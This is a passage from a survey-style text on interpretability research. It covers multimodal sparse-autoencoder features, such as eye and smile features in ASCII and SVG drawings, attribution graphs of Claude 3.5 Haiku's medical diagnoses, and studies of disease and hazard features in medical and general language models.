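Some later studies included images in the dictionary's training. *Line of Sight* (2025) argues that the features a dictionary learns depend heavily on its data, so a multimodal dictionary needs balanced amounts of paired images and text. Its own dictionary was trained on a set of 1.2 million captioned images. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a "smile" feature in the image-text model CLIP, and the feature's top examples in both text and images contain smiles. A match between text and images is less remarkable in CLIP, because CLIP is trained to give a picture and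 its caption similar representations.

### Faces made of typed characters

A model can also encounter a picture as text. ASCII art builds pictures out of typed characters, such as two @ signs for eyes. SVG describes a picture in code, as a list of shapes with coordinates. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, an informal Anthropic research update, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) examined which features fire on such drawings.

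The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG and deleted every comment that named the face or its parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fired on the eyes of the ASCII face, on the circles that form the eyes in the SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages. These inputs share almost no characters, so the feature can't depend on a particular word or symbol.

In the ASCII art, the feature activated on a pair of @ signs only after an underscore for the top of the head and slashes for the forehead. In the SVG code, it activated on a small circle only after a larger circle had established a face. When the team moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the activation disappeared, although the whole face was still there. The model processes text from beginning to end, so its activation at an early circle can't depend on later lines. The color of the circles and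 the number of characters in each line of ASCII art also affected the activation.

The team then tested the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a more complex SVG, a drawing of a dog. Features for eyes, nose and mouth fired on the matching parts of the dog and also on the ASCII face. The eye feature also fired to some extent on the dog's ears and nose. The researchers compare this to people seeing faces in clouds.

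The clearest misfire involved the dog's collar. In the original code, a "mouth and lips" feature fired most strongly on the left jowl, which comes after the eyes. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature fired most strongly on the collar, a rounded red rectangle, and stayed active as far as the bell. They don't know whether the feature was responding to the collar's shape and color or to its position near the eyes. Changing the collar's color and shape without moving it would help distinguish these explanations.

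Order also mattered in a human artist's drawing of a dog. The artist had drawn the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code, a nose feature fired. Reordering shapes that don't overlap doesn't change the finished picture, so these features track what can be inferred from the code so far rather than the finished picture.

### Turning a smile into a frown

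To test whether such features also affect what the model draws, Tarng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar picture. The mouth in their sample is a curve from the point (30, 60) to the point (70, 60), with a control point at (50, 80) that pulls its middle downward. SVG measures height from the top of the picture, and the middle of the curve is at

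y = ¼ × 60 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 60 = 70

This is lower on the page than the corners at 60, so the face smiles. A control point at height 60 would make the mouth straight, and one at 40 would put its middle at 50 and make the face frown. Changing a number therefore changes the expression, and the code contains no word for a smile.

Without steering, the model drew another smiling face. When the team set a "say smile" feature to negative values, it drew a frown, and at a setting about halfway between the two, it drew a straight mouth. The same feature turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Turning up "say wrinkles" added wrinkles to the face, and turning up "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

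The "say" features make particular output words more likely. They worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input, which is consistent with the difference between input and output features that Arad and colleagues found in Gemma 2. The researchers found the "say" features using ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, and the same features also worked on geometry.

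These features activate on both a cartoon dog's face and a human face, so they represent parts of faces in general. Features for injuries could be equally broad. If a "broken leg" feature activates as strongly on a veterinarian's notes as on a hospital's, its activation alone doesn't show that the model is representing an injured person.

The published drawings include no wounded or dead figure, but the method would work for one. Cartoonists often draw an X in place of each eye to show that a character is dead. If a death feature fired on an X inside a face but not on the same X in a game of tic-tac-toe, it would pass the same kind of context test as the eye feature did.

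### Matching text features to parts of a photograph

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used open models to measure how well text features describe ordinary photographs, which Anthropic's examples don't show. They connected a vision encoder to Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 through a projector, a single linear step that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. They trained only the projector and left the encoder, the language model and its text dictionary unchanged.

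A projector normally learns to make the language model produce the right caption or answer. The researchers added a second term to the loss:

L = L(text) + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Here e is the activation at an image patch and SAE(e) is the text dictionary's reconstruction of it. The extra term is small only if features learned from text can reconstruct the activation, so training pushes patch activations toward directions the dictionary already covers.

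The team then looked up the most active features' labels on Neuronpedia and had a language model judge whether they matched something in the image. On average, the extra term more than tripled the rate of matches. Without it, activations for image patches came to resemble those for text in Gemma's later layers, but not in Llama's. Text features may therefore not fire on photographs in every model.

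A matching feature may also fire in the wrong place. The researchers checked whether the image patch that most strongly activated a feature lay within the matching object, such as a cat for a "cat" feature. With Gemma 2 2B, it did 93 percent of the time when the image encoder was DINOv2, but only 20 percent of the time when it was CLIP. They suggest that CLIP's training favors a summary of the whole image over local detail. In a photograph of two people, one with a bandaged head, the encoder alone could therefore cause a "bandage" feature to peak on the wrong person.

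Kravets and colleagues also edited individual image patches. They subtracted a feature's direction to remove an object and added a different feature's direction to replace one. For example, they could make the model describe a running dog as a running cat. Their method improved on the best vision-only baseline by 35 percent at removing objects and 47 percent at replacing them. These edits are causal evidence that the model uses the same directions for patches and words, at least after training that encourages it. Subtracting a "wound" direction from the patches that show a cut arm would test whether the model still describes an injury.

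### Pictures of people in danger

Few studies seem to have shown a general model pictures of wounds or corpses and reported which features fire. Some safety research comes close. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) takes directions from CLIP's weights, rather than from a sparse autoencoder, and sorts them into categories that include violence, self-harm and shocking images. It then removes or reverses them to make image search safer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) found 1,061 candidate features for unsafe combinations of image and text in Google's PaliGemma 2, but it mainly tested whether removing features reduced unsafe replies, not whether features detect injuries.

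The construction study introduced earlier, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, is closer to the subject because it concerns a person about to be hurt. It used 355 pairs of edited photographs, each pair showing the same worker once within reach of an excavator and once well away from it. The features for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model for images and text, came from a sparse autoencoder trained on 50,000 varied images.

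The study scored features by AUROC, the probability that a feature activates more strongly on a randomly chosen positive image than on a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 means the feature separates the two groups no better than chance.

| What the score measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single feature for a worker | 0.857 |
| Best single feature for an excavator | 0.826 |
| Best single feature for a worker within reach | 0.548 |
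| Classifier for a worker within reach, using the whole activation | 0.824 |
| The model's own answer about the hazard | 0.681 |

A classifier could extract the distance from the activation, but no single feature carried much of that information. Someone searching this dictionary for a "person in danger" feature would find features for the person and the machine, and could easily mistake the combination for a representation of danger.

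The model's answers show a similar problem, depending more on whether a worker is present than on how close the worker is to the machine. The model called about three-quarters of the scenes hazardous when the worker was far from the machine, but only 11 percent of the same scenes with the worker removed. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score by 1.48, which is 2.4 times the 0.62 added by moving that worker within reach.

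However, the classifier scored 0.521, close to chance, on unedited photographs with human safety labels. It may have learned something specific to pictures with one neatly pasted worker, so the study gives only limited support to the idea that the model has a general representation of danger from machines.

### Features learned from scans

Dictionaries trained on medical images learn from pictures of bodies rather than from writing about them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the output of two image models, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. BiomedParse specializes in biomedical images, while DINOv3 is a general-purpose model trained on images without labels. As a control, they used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

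| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUROC on anatomy tasks, full output | 0.907 | 0.912 | – |
| AUROC on anatomy tasks, features | 90.2% of the above | 93.0% of the above | 0.606–0.651 |
| AUROC with only ten features | 87.8% of full | 82.4% of full | – |
| Similarity of retrieved images, five features | 97.7% of full | 92.8% of full | – |
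| Labels identified correctly | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | – |

Autoencoders trained on the random network sometimes reconstructed its output better than any of DINOv3's autoencoders reconstructed theirs, but the random network's features were poor at identifying anatomy. This is again evidence that good reconstruction does little to show that features are meaningful. Heap and colleagues found something similar with labels for random language models.

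The ten-feature result is impressive, but 87.8 percent overstates it if that figure is a simple ratio to the full AUROC of 0.907. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 55 percent of the full score. Ten features would score about 0.80. Measured from chance, they would keep (0.80 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5), or a little under three-quarters of BiomedParse's performance. By the same calculation, DINOv3's ten features would keep about 61 percent.

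For retrieval, the team described each image by its five strongest features and searched for images with similar descriptions. The retrieved images were almost as close to the original as those found with the full output (cosine similarity of 0.954 versus 0.976 for BiomedParse). But a single feature already gave 0.93, perhaps because BiomedParse represents most images similarly, so that even a crude search would score well. A score for randomly chosen images would show whether this is the case.

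MedGemma 27B, a Google model for medical text and images, labeled each feature using some of its top images and details such as the type of scan and the anatomy shown. A separate run of MedGemma then tried to pick the right label out of five. The results of 70 and 83 out of 100 are good, since chance would give 20, but they cover only the 100 features from each model that scored best on a measure of consistency.

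That score is high when a feature's top images contain the same few organs. DINOv3 scored up to 0.714 and BiomedParse at most 0.394, so the model without a medical specialty had the cleaner features by this measure. But slices at the height of the liver usually show the same neighboring organs too, so a feature could score well by responding to the slice's height in the body rather than to the liver itself. Scans of patients who have had an organ removed would help distinguish the two explanations.

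The dataset covers normal anatomy and excludes scans with disease, so the study is about features for healthy organs, scan types and viewing angles. It can't show whether a tumor or a fracture would have its own feature.

### Disease features in scans and in reports

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 sick patients. They trained a separate autoencoder on each kind of data and got 343 features from the scans, 3,315 from the reports and 627 from the laboratory results.

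The team tested whether each of 4,285 features predicted any of 141 diseases that began one to four years after the scan. Because this meant 604,185 tests, they accepted an association only if its p-value was below 0.05 / 604,185, or about 8 in 100 million. They found 4,463 associations with higher risk that met this standard, across 397 features. The scan features passed 4.65 percent of their tests, compared with 0.18 percent for the report features.

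The scan features included one for an enlarged spleen and one for fluid in the abdomen. A report feature for liver cirrhosis predicted later liver cancer. A one-standard-deviation increase in its strength multiplied the odds of that cancer by 2.45 in the first group of patients and by 1.64 to 2.55 in three other groups. This predictive link is better evidence about a disease feature than a plausible label, because the outcome is independent of the label. But it doesn't show what the feature responds to, since a feature for a drainage tube could also predict disease.

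Nearly half of the scan features that predicted disease corresponded to things the radiologists' reports didn't consistently mention, so a dictionary trained only on reports would probably not have learned them. Holland and colleagues found the enlarged spleen feature in the output of an image model, and a report feature for enlarged spleens would belong to a different model. The two features' activations could correlate across patients, but neither feature would be multimodal, because neither would fire on both the scan and the text.

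### An X-ray model that responds to formal wording

A text dictionary can also help explain errors in a model that takes scans as input. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning, and found that medical models often changed their answers when a question was reworded. MedGemma 4B, for instance, answered "yes" when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and "no" when asked about radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung, which is the same condition.

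To find the cause, the researchers took 158 clear cases from MedGemma 4B and compared the model's features before and after the rewording. They used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 features for layer 17 of 34. Google DeepMind made it for an ordinary Gemma model, so any existing labels might not apply to MedGemma. The researchers tested the most important feature from scratch.

This feature, number 3818, looked at first as if it might concern a disease, because in one case its strength rose by 268 when a question about fluid around the lungs was reworded. But it responded to how formal the question was:

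| Question | Strength of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

Both questions in the first pair contain "evidence" and name the same condition, so neither the word nor the disease can explain the difference. The second pair is weaker evidence because "cardiomegaly" is a medical term and "big heart" isn't.

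The researchers then subtracted the feature's change from the activation for the reworded question. On average, this undid 45 percent of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. The answer flips back only if the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" crosses zero. For example, if rewording moved this difference from +1 to −2, undoing 45 percent of the shift would bring it to −0.65, and the answer would still be "no".

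The recovery was between 40 and 48 percent for an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. This similarity fits a feature that isn't about any particular disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that formal wording makes the model more reluctant to say "yes". But in one of their own examples, MedGemma answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" Other features must contribute to at least some of the changes.

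Setting feature 3818 to zero for every question reduced the share of questions with inconsistent answers from 15.6 to 10.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. It also made the answers depend slightly more on the X-ray. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the unmodified model gave the same answer 66 percent of the time. The larger MedGemma 27B was more consistent across rewordings, but it gave the same answer to a blank image 85 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is harmless, since "no" is a sensible answer for both a healthy chest and a blank image, but a model's answers can also be consistent partly because they depend little on the X-ray.

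### Form, meaning and the word "wound"

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether a system can learn what "wound" means from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that it can't. In their view, meaning connects an expression with something outside language, and a system trained only on the form of language has access only to the expressions.

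"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help. On this view, a text-only model could learn that "wound" appears with "bandage" and "bleeding" without connecting any of these words to an injured body.

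Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models trained on text and models trained on images converge on similar representations, because both kinds of data come from the same world. Part of their evidence is that the more capable a language model is, the more closely the similarities it represents between items match those in vision models. If this holds for injuries, a text model would place burns close to scalds and far from fractures, much as an image model does, even without training on pictures of them.

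The photographs that activate Claude 3 Sonnet's features don't settle whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder only on text, but the model itself accepts pictures and must have learned from them. The drawings have the same problem, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 aren't text-only models either. Web pages also contain a lot of SVG code in which the author has named the shapes, so a model could learn from text that a small circle inside a larger one is often an eye. Bender and Koller could describe that as one form predicting another. The eye feature does count against a cruder version of their view, in which a model learns only which words occur together, because the feature depends on how the parts of a drawing are arranged.

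The experiments by Kravets and colleagues are more relevant because Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 had learned only from text. A linear projector can rotate and stretch a vision encoder's output, but it can't create complicated new categories. Its success therefore suggests that the encoder and the language models already had similar categories, as Huh and colleagues would predict. But the projector was trained on more than a million pairs of images and text, and the matches were much rarer without the extra training term. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that those pairs supplied the missing connection.

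The medical studies also give some support to both sides. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, yet many of its features correspond to anatomy that a language model can name, which is the kind of shared structure that Huh and colleagues expect. Radiologists seldom write about some of the other scan features, which points to a limit that neither argument depends on. A text model can't learn what nobody writes down, however well its representations otherwise match those of an image model.

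Researchers could test this directly by combining these methods. They would train a projector for a text-only model on captioned photographs that contained no injuries, then show the model a cut arm and a healthy one. If the text dictionary's "wound" feature fired only on the cut arm, the model would have recognized in an image a kind of injury it knew only from text. If the feature did not fire, it would seem more likely that the matches in earlier experiments came from the captions.

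## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a patient's symptoms

A catalog lists features one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model combines its "headache" and "pregnancy" features into a diagnosis. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) looked for such combinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The study traced how features activated one another between a prompt and its answer, and four of its examples are short medical cases. The model is old, but few later studies follow a diagnosis in as much detail.

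### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains but not how the neurons produced it. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, also using only a few active features. Researchers can therefore replace the neurons with these features and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

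Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describe a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains the directions they write to layer ℓ. The loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, summed over all layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

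Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model", which copies the original imperfectly. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only 50 percent of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore add the errors back in for each prompt they study and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The outputs then match exactly, although the two models could still compute them in different ways.

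An attribution graph extends attribution from the model's output to the links between features. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's strength and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. With the attention patterns fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

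| Source feature | Strength | Weight | Edge to "preeclampsia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pregnancy | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| high blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| headache | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| liver problem | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total is 4.0, so if the threshold is 3, the "preeclampsia" feature is active with a strength of 4.0. Without the pregnancy feature, the total would be 1.6 and the "preeclampsia" feature would be inactive, while removing the headache feature would have little effect.

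The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Automatic pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but loses a fifth of the behavior the graph explains. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the groups. The graphs include the information that attention moves from one token to another, but they don't show why the model moved it.

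### A pregnant patient with a headache

The main medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was proteinuria (protein in the urine).

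Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never names the condition. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe two routes Claude could have taken. The direct route goes from the words in the prompt to words that often appear near them in medical text, while the indirect route goes through the disease. On the direct route, edges would run from the symptoms to "visual disturbances" with no diagnosis in between.

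The main path in the graph was indirect. Features for the pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results activated a group of preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure. This makes medical sense, since preeclampsia is a disease of pregnancy. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including visual problems and proteinuria.

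Features for other possible diagnoses were active too, mainly gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause upper right abdominal pain. The simplified diagram leaves out many other active medical features, some of which have little apparent relevance.

Some features in the preeclampsia group respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", others to discussions of its symptoms, and others to almost any text about the condition. Queloz and Beckmann point out that speaking of "the" preeclampsia feature hides these differences.

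The features that respond most strongly to the disease's name are the most informative about abstraction, because here they were active on a description of the disease that didn't name it. It is less clear whether they stay inactive when the disease is absent. Giving the same patient a normal blood pressure of 110/70 would show whether pregnancy and abdominal pain are enough to activate these features.

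### Suppressing the diagnosis

To check that the preeclampsia features affected the answer, Lindsey and colleagues ran the original model with these features set to a negative multiple of their normal strength. The features for the other signs of preeclampsia stopped activating, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders, the alternative diagnosis. The researchers had labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the result.

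The prompt was the same in both runs, so a direct route from its words can't fully explain the original answer. It is less certain that the gallbladder features produced the new answer once preeclampsia was suppressed. Loss of appetite accompanies many illnesses, especially ones that cause nausea, so it might be a reasonable default question. The negative strengths are also unnatural and could have side effects.

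The same paper reports a stronger kind of test, using a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The medical equivalent would be to replace the preeclampsia features with appendicitis features and see whether Claude asks about pain moving to the lower right of the abdomen. Lindsey and colleagues don't report a swap like this for the medical cases.

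In this example, the model infers a disease from a patient's condition and uses it to predict what else might be wrong, so it represents illness as more than a topic. The graph shows the order of these inferences, which may differ from the order of causes in the body. For example, pregnancy makes preeclampsia possible and high blood pressure is a sign of it, but the graph shows both as inputs to the diagnosis.

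Asking the model about treatment could show whether it distinguishes causes from signs. Blood pressure drugs treat a sign of preeclampsia but not the disease itself, while delivering the baby usually ends the disease. If the model represents causes, the two treatments should affect the features for the patient's other symptoms differently.

### Neck stiffness, a rash and chest pain

The three shorter cases are less clear-cut. In one, a woman gets a severe headache at the gym, and Claude suggests asking about neck stiffness. Headache features activated features for subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, and these promoted the word "neck". The hemorrhage features also helped activate features for meningitis, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. Both conditions can cause a stiff neck, so the link between their features may reflect that similarity more than reasoning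 about this patient.

The second case describes a student with a fever, confusion and a stiff neck. Features for the stiff neck activated meningitis features, which promoted "rash".

The third case is a 45-year-old man with a month of growing fatigue and breathlessness, whose ankles swell by evening. Claude suggests asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles and breathlessness clearly contributed to the features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted the word "chest", but none of the listed symptoms contributed much to them.

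Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about because it helps tell the two conditions apart: acute coronary syndrome is more likely to cause sudden, severe pain. But a model could ask the same question without comparing them, if both diagnoses made the word "chest" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph which had happened. After answering, Claude explained that chest pain would raise the suspicion of a life-threatening condition, but they couldn't tell whether that had influenced its choice either.

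One could test this with a patient for whom both diagnoses make chest pain likely but another symptom would distinguish them. The model's question should be about the other symptom if it compares diagnoses, and still about chest pain if it adds up associations.

### How much four cases can show

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They also describe their medical prompts as simple, with textbook symptoms. The cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a diagnosis as an intermediate step toward an answer, but they don't show how often it does.

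Queloz and Beckmann argue that such a graph can justify only local trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of patient. They contrast it with a small circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that performs addition on plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Because the same circuit handles all of these, finding it gives a reason to trust the model on new sums, whereas finding a link from high blood pressure to preeclampsia gives no reason to trust a model on malaria.

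The prompts are also written like case reports, whereas someone at home might write "my head hurts and there's a pain under my ribs" without knowing their blood pressure. Each prompt has only one patient, so the graphs can't show whether the model would assign the illness to the right person if there were two.

Outside researchers can now examine more cases in open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes circuit-tracer, an open-source program that computes attribution graphs, and notes that Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images, so a similar study could start with a photograph of swollen ankles.

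### Dictionaries made from medical text

*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) had already linked features to diagnoses in a much smaller model, a 110-million-parameter medical model that assigns billing codes to hospital notes. Researchers usually explain such a model's choice by highlighting the words it gave the most attention. For "postoperative wound infection", this method highlighted the word "and".

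A sparse autoencoder showed that the model's activation at the word "and" contained a feature for wounds failing to heal, presumably because the model had mixed in information from the surrounding words. Lindsey and colleagues similarly observed that Claude often stores important information at periods and line breaks. Anyone who labels a medical feature only by the word it fires on could therefore miss its meaning.

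Wu and colleagues linked features to codes by ablating each active feature and measuring the change in the probability of every code. Ablating a "depression" feature, for example, should lower the probability of depressive disorders and leave wound infection about the same. With these links, they could explain 91 percent of the seemingly irrelevant common words that attention had highlighted, more than with any of the simpler methods they tried. The standard was generous, because an explanation counted if the right code was among the top ten for any strongly active feature, which gave a word with several such features several chances.

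Training an autoencoder on medical text also helps with general-purpose models. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At similar sparsity, these autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general Gemma Scope ones. They also had specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

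The Claude 3 Sonnet catalog left open whether gaps in a dictionary come from the model or from the autoencoder's training data. Gemma 2 was the model in both cases here, so at least some of the missing medical detail must be due to the autoencoder. But most of the new training text was exam questions, which favor memorable diseases, so the resulting dictionary may be less useful for ordinary hospital notes.

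### Maps of medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, asked which layers handle medical information in five open models. They used no sparse autoencoders. Instead, they combined four methods:

- They measured how well activations for different diseases, symptoms or drugs formed separate clusters.
- They calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to the weights in each layer.
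- They skipped one layer at a time and had GPT-4o grade the damage to the answers.
- They copied a layer's output from one prompt into another, which researchers call activation patching.

Patching scores range from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full change of answer). Suppose the model favors "angina" over "pneumonia" by 4 points on one prompt, and "pneumonia" over "angina" by 2 points on another. If copying one layer's output from the first prompt into the second makes the model favor "angina" by 1 point, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

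For Llama 3.3 70B, the combined results were as follows.

| Subject | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

These ranges are wide, and the procedure would have found some even if medical knowledge were spread evenly across layers. Three of the methods select the layers that score in roughly the top quarter, however little the scores differ. Running the same procedure on recipes would show whether the ranges are specific to medicine.

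In layer 37, Llama's representation of a person's age jumps between 17 and 18. The body changes little at 18, so the jump probably reflects the legal and social line between children and adults. Most of the models also grouped drugs more by medical specialty than by how they work. Both results suggest that the models organize medical information partly by how people write about it.

The researchers also described the stages of four diseases, from perfect health to death. At some layers, late stages of Parkinson's disease were closer to health than earlier stages were. This may come from the method, because the researchers compared positions after heavily compressing the activations, which can distort distances. If the ordering is real, it would be alarming in a model that has to judge how ill someone is. Unlike Claude's attribution graphs, the maps don't show whether symptoms lead to diagnoses.

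### Disease features in hospital notes

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent search for disease features in language models. The researchers used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each with a main diagnosis assigned by professional coders, and sorted them into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then searched the dictionaries of 11 Qwen and Gemma models for features that distinguish the categories. Because people supplied the diagnoses, the study didn't depend on labels written by a language model.

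At the best layer, the best single features had AUROC scores of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Classifiers that used the whole activation scored 0.90 to 0.93 in all but one of the models. The team also took the ten best features for each category and counted how many were active on other texts. These are the averages for the Qwen models:

| Text | Active features out of ten |
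|---|---|
| Full note from the category | 10, by design |
| Name of a disease in the category | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the category | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full note from the neighboring category | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about sports, food or geography | at most 0.016 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to a patient's story more than to the names of diseases. That would make them nearly the opposite of GPT-2's early "dying" feature, which responds only to a word. Length may explain part of the difference, since a long note gives a feature more chances to fire than a three-word diagnosis, but it can't explain the low numbers for neighboring categories, whose notes are also long. A textbook chapter on heart disease would be a useful further test because it is long and on the right subject but doesn't describe a patient.

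The team also combined features into one direction per category and added that direction to the activation while the model classified a note. In one Qwen model, this raised the average probability of the correct category from 0.376 to about 0.445, and about two-thirds of the gain remained after subtracting the effect of random directions. The effects were much smaller in the six Gemma models and statistically indistinguishable from zero in two of them, so the paper's claim that all 11 models use these directions is too strong.

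In the Qwen models, steering worked best at layers about 60 to 85 percent of the way through the network, although nearly all layers distinguished the categories about equally well. This is another reason for caution about knowledge maps, since a layer can contain information about a disease without being a good place to change the answer.

### When the information doesn't reach the answer

A model can also represent a medical danger and still fail to mention it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a cardiac emergency. Its answers identified 65 of the hazards (45 percent), but a classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

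The researchers report a gap of 53 percentage points. The gap is surely real, but its size is uncertain because AUROC measures only ranking, while the 45 percent also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm.

The team found 3,695 features associated with hazards and increased the activations of the top 20. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled none of the 65 correct answers, which suggests that the intervention barely affected the model. The dictionary was probably the problem. Its 16,384 features were learned from only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, and about 1,455 were active on each token, which is not very sparse. A different method, which pushed the model's activations toward those of correctly identified hazards, corrected 19 of the misses and spoiled four correct answers.

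The answer format may affect how a model uses what it represents. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models on 60 cases in patients' own words. Each model either answered freely or chose a letter for one of four levels of urgency. The 4B Gemma model was 17 percentage points more accurate when it answered freely, but the 12B one was 10 points less accurate.

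In both formats, medical features fired on the patient's story, and classifiers could identify the emergencies from it with an AUROC of at least 0.95. But the medical features were inactive at the token where the model was about to choose a letter. In the Gemma models, features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91 percent of the direct contributions to the letters, by absolute value.

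The 12B model still chose an acceptable letter in 82 percent of these cases, so information about the patient must have influenced the choice. The researchers followed only three medical features per layer and counted only direct contributions. An attribution graph would also include indirect ones, such as a symptom feature activating a diagnosis feature, which then activates a feature for "option D".

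## Whether injury and death are tied to particular people

A model can have features for pain, wounds and dying without representing whose pain or death a passage describes. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku diagnosed patients, including the woman with signs of preeclampsia, but each prompt had only one patient, so the symptoms couldn't belong to anyone else. Features for famous people are another way to study this, because their top examples often mention how the person died.

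### Famous people and their deaths

Templeton and colleagues found many features for famous people in Claude 3 Sonnet. They print five of the top examples for each person, and for several people these include a death or human remains.

| Feature | Person | Examples about death | Some other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M/2123312 | Margaret Thatcher | Two announcements that she has died | Her arrival in Downing Street, her working-class voters |
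| 4M/1068589 | Amelia Earhart | A question about whether some bones are hers | Her attempt to fly around the world |
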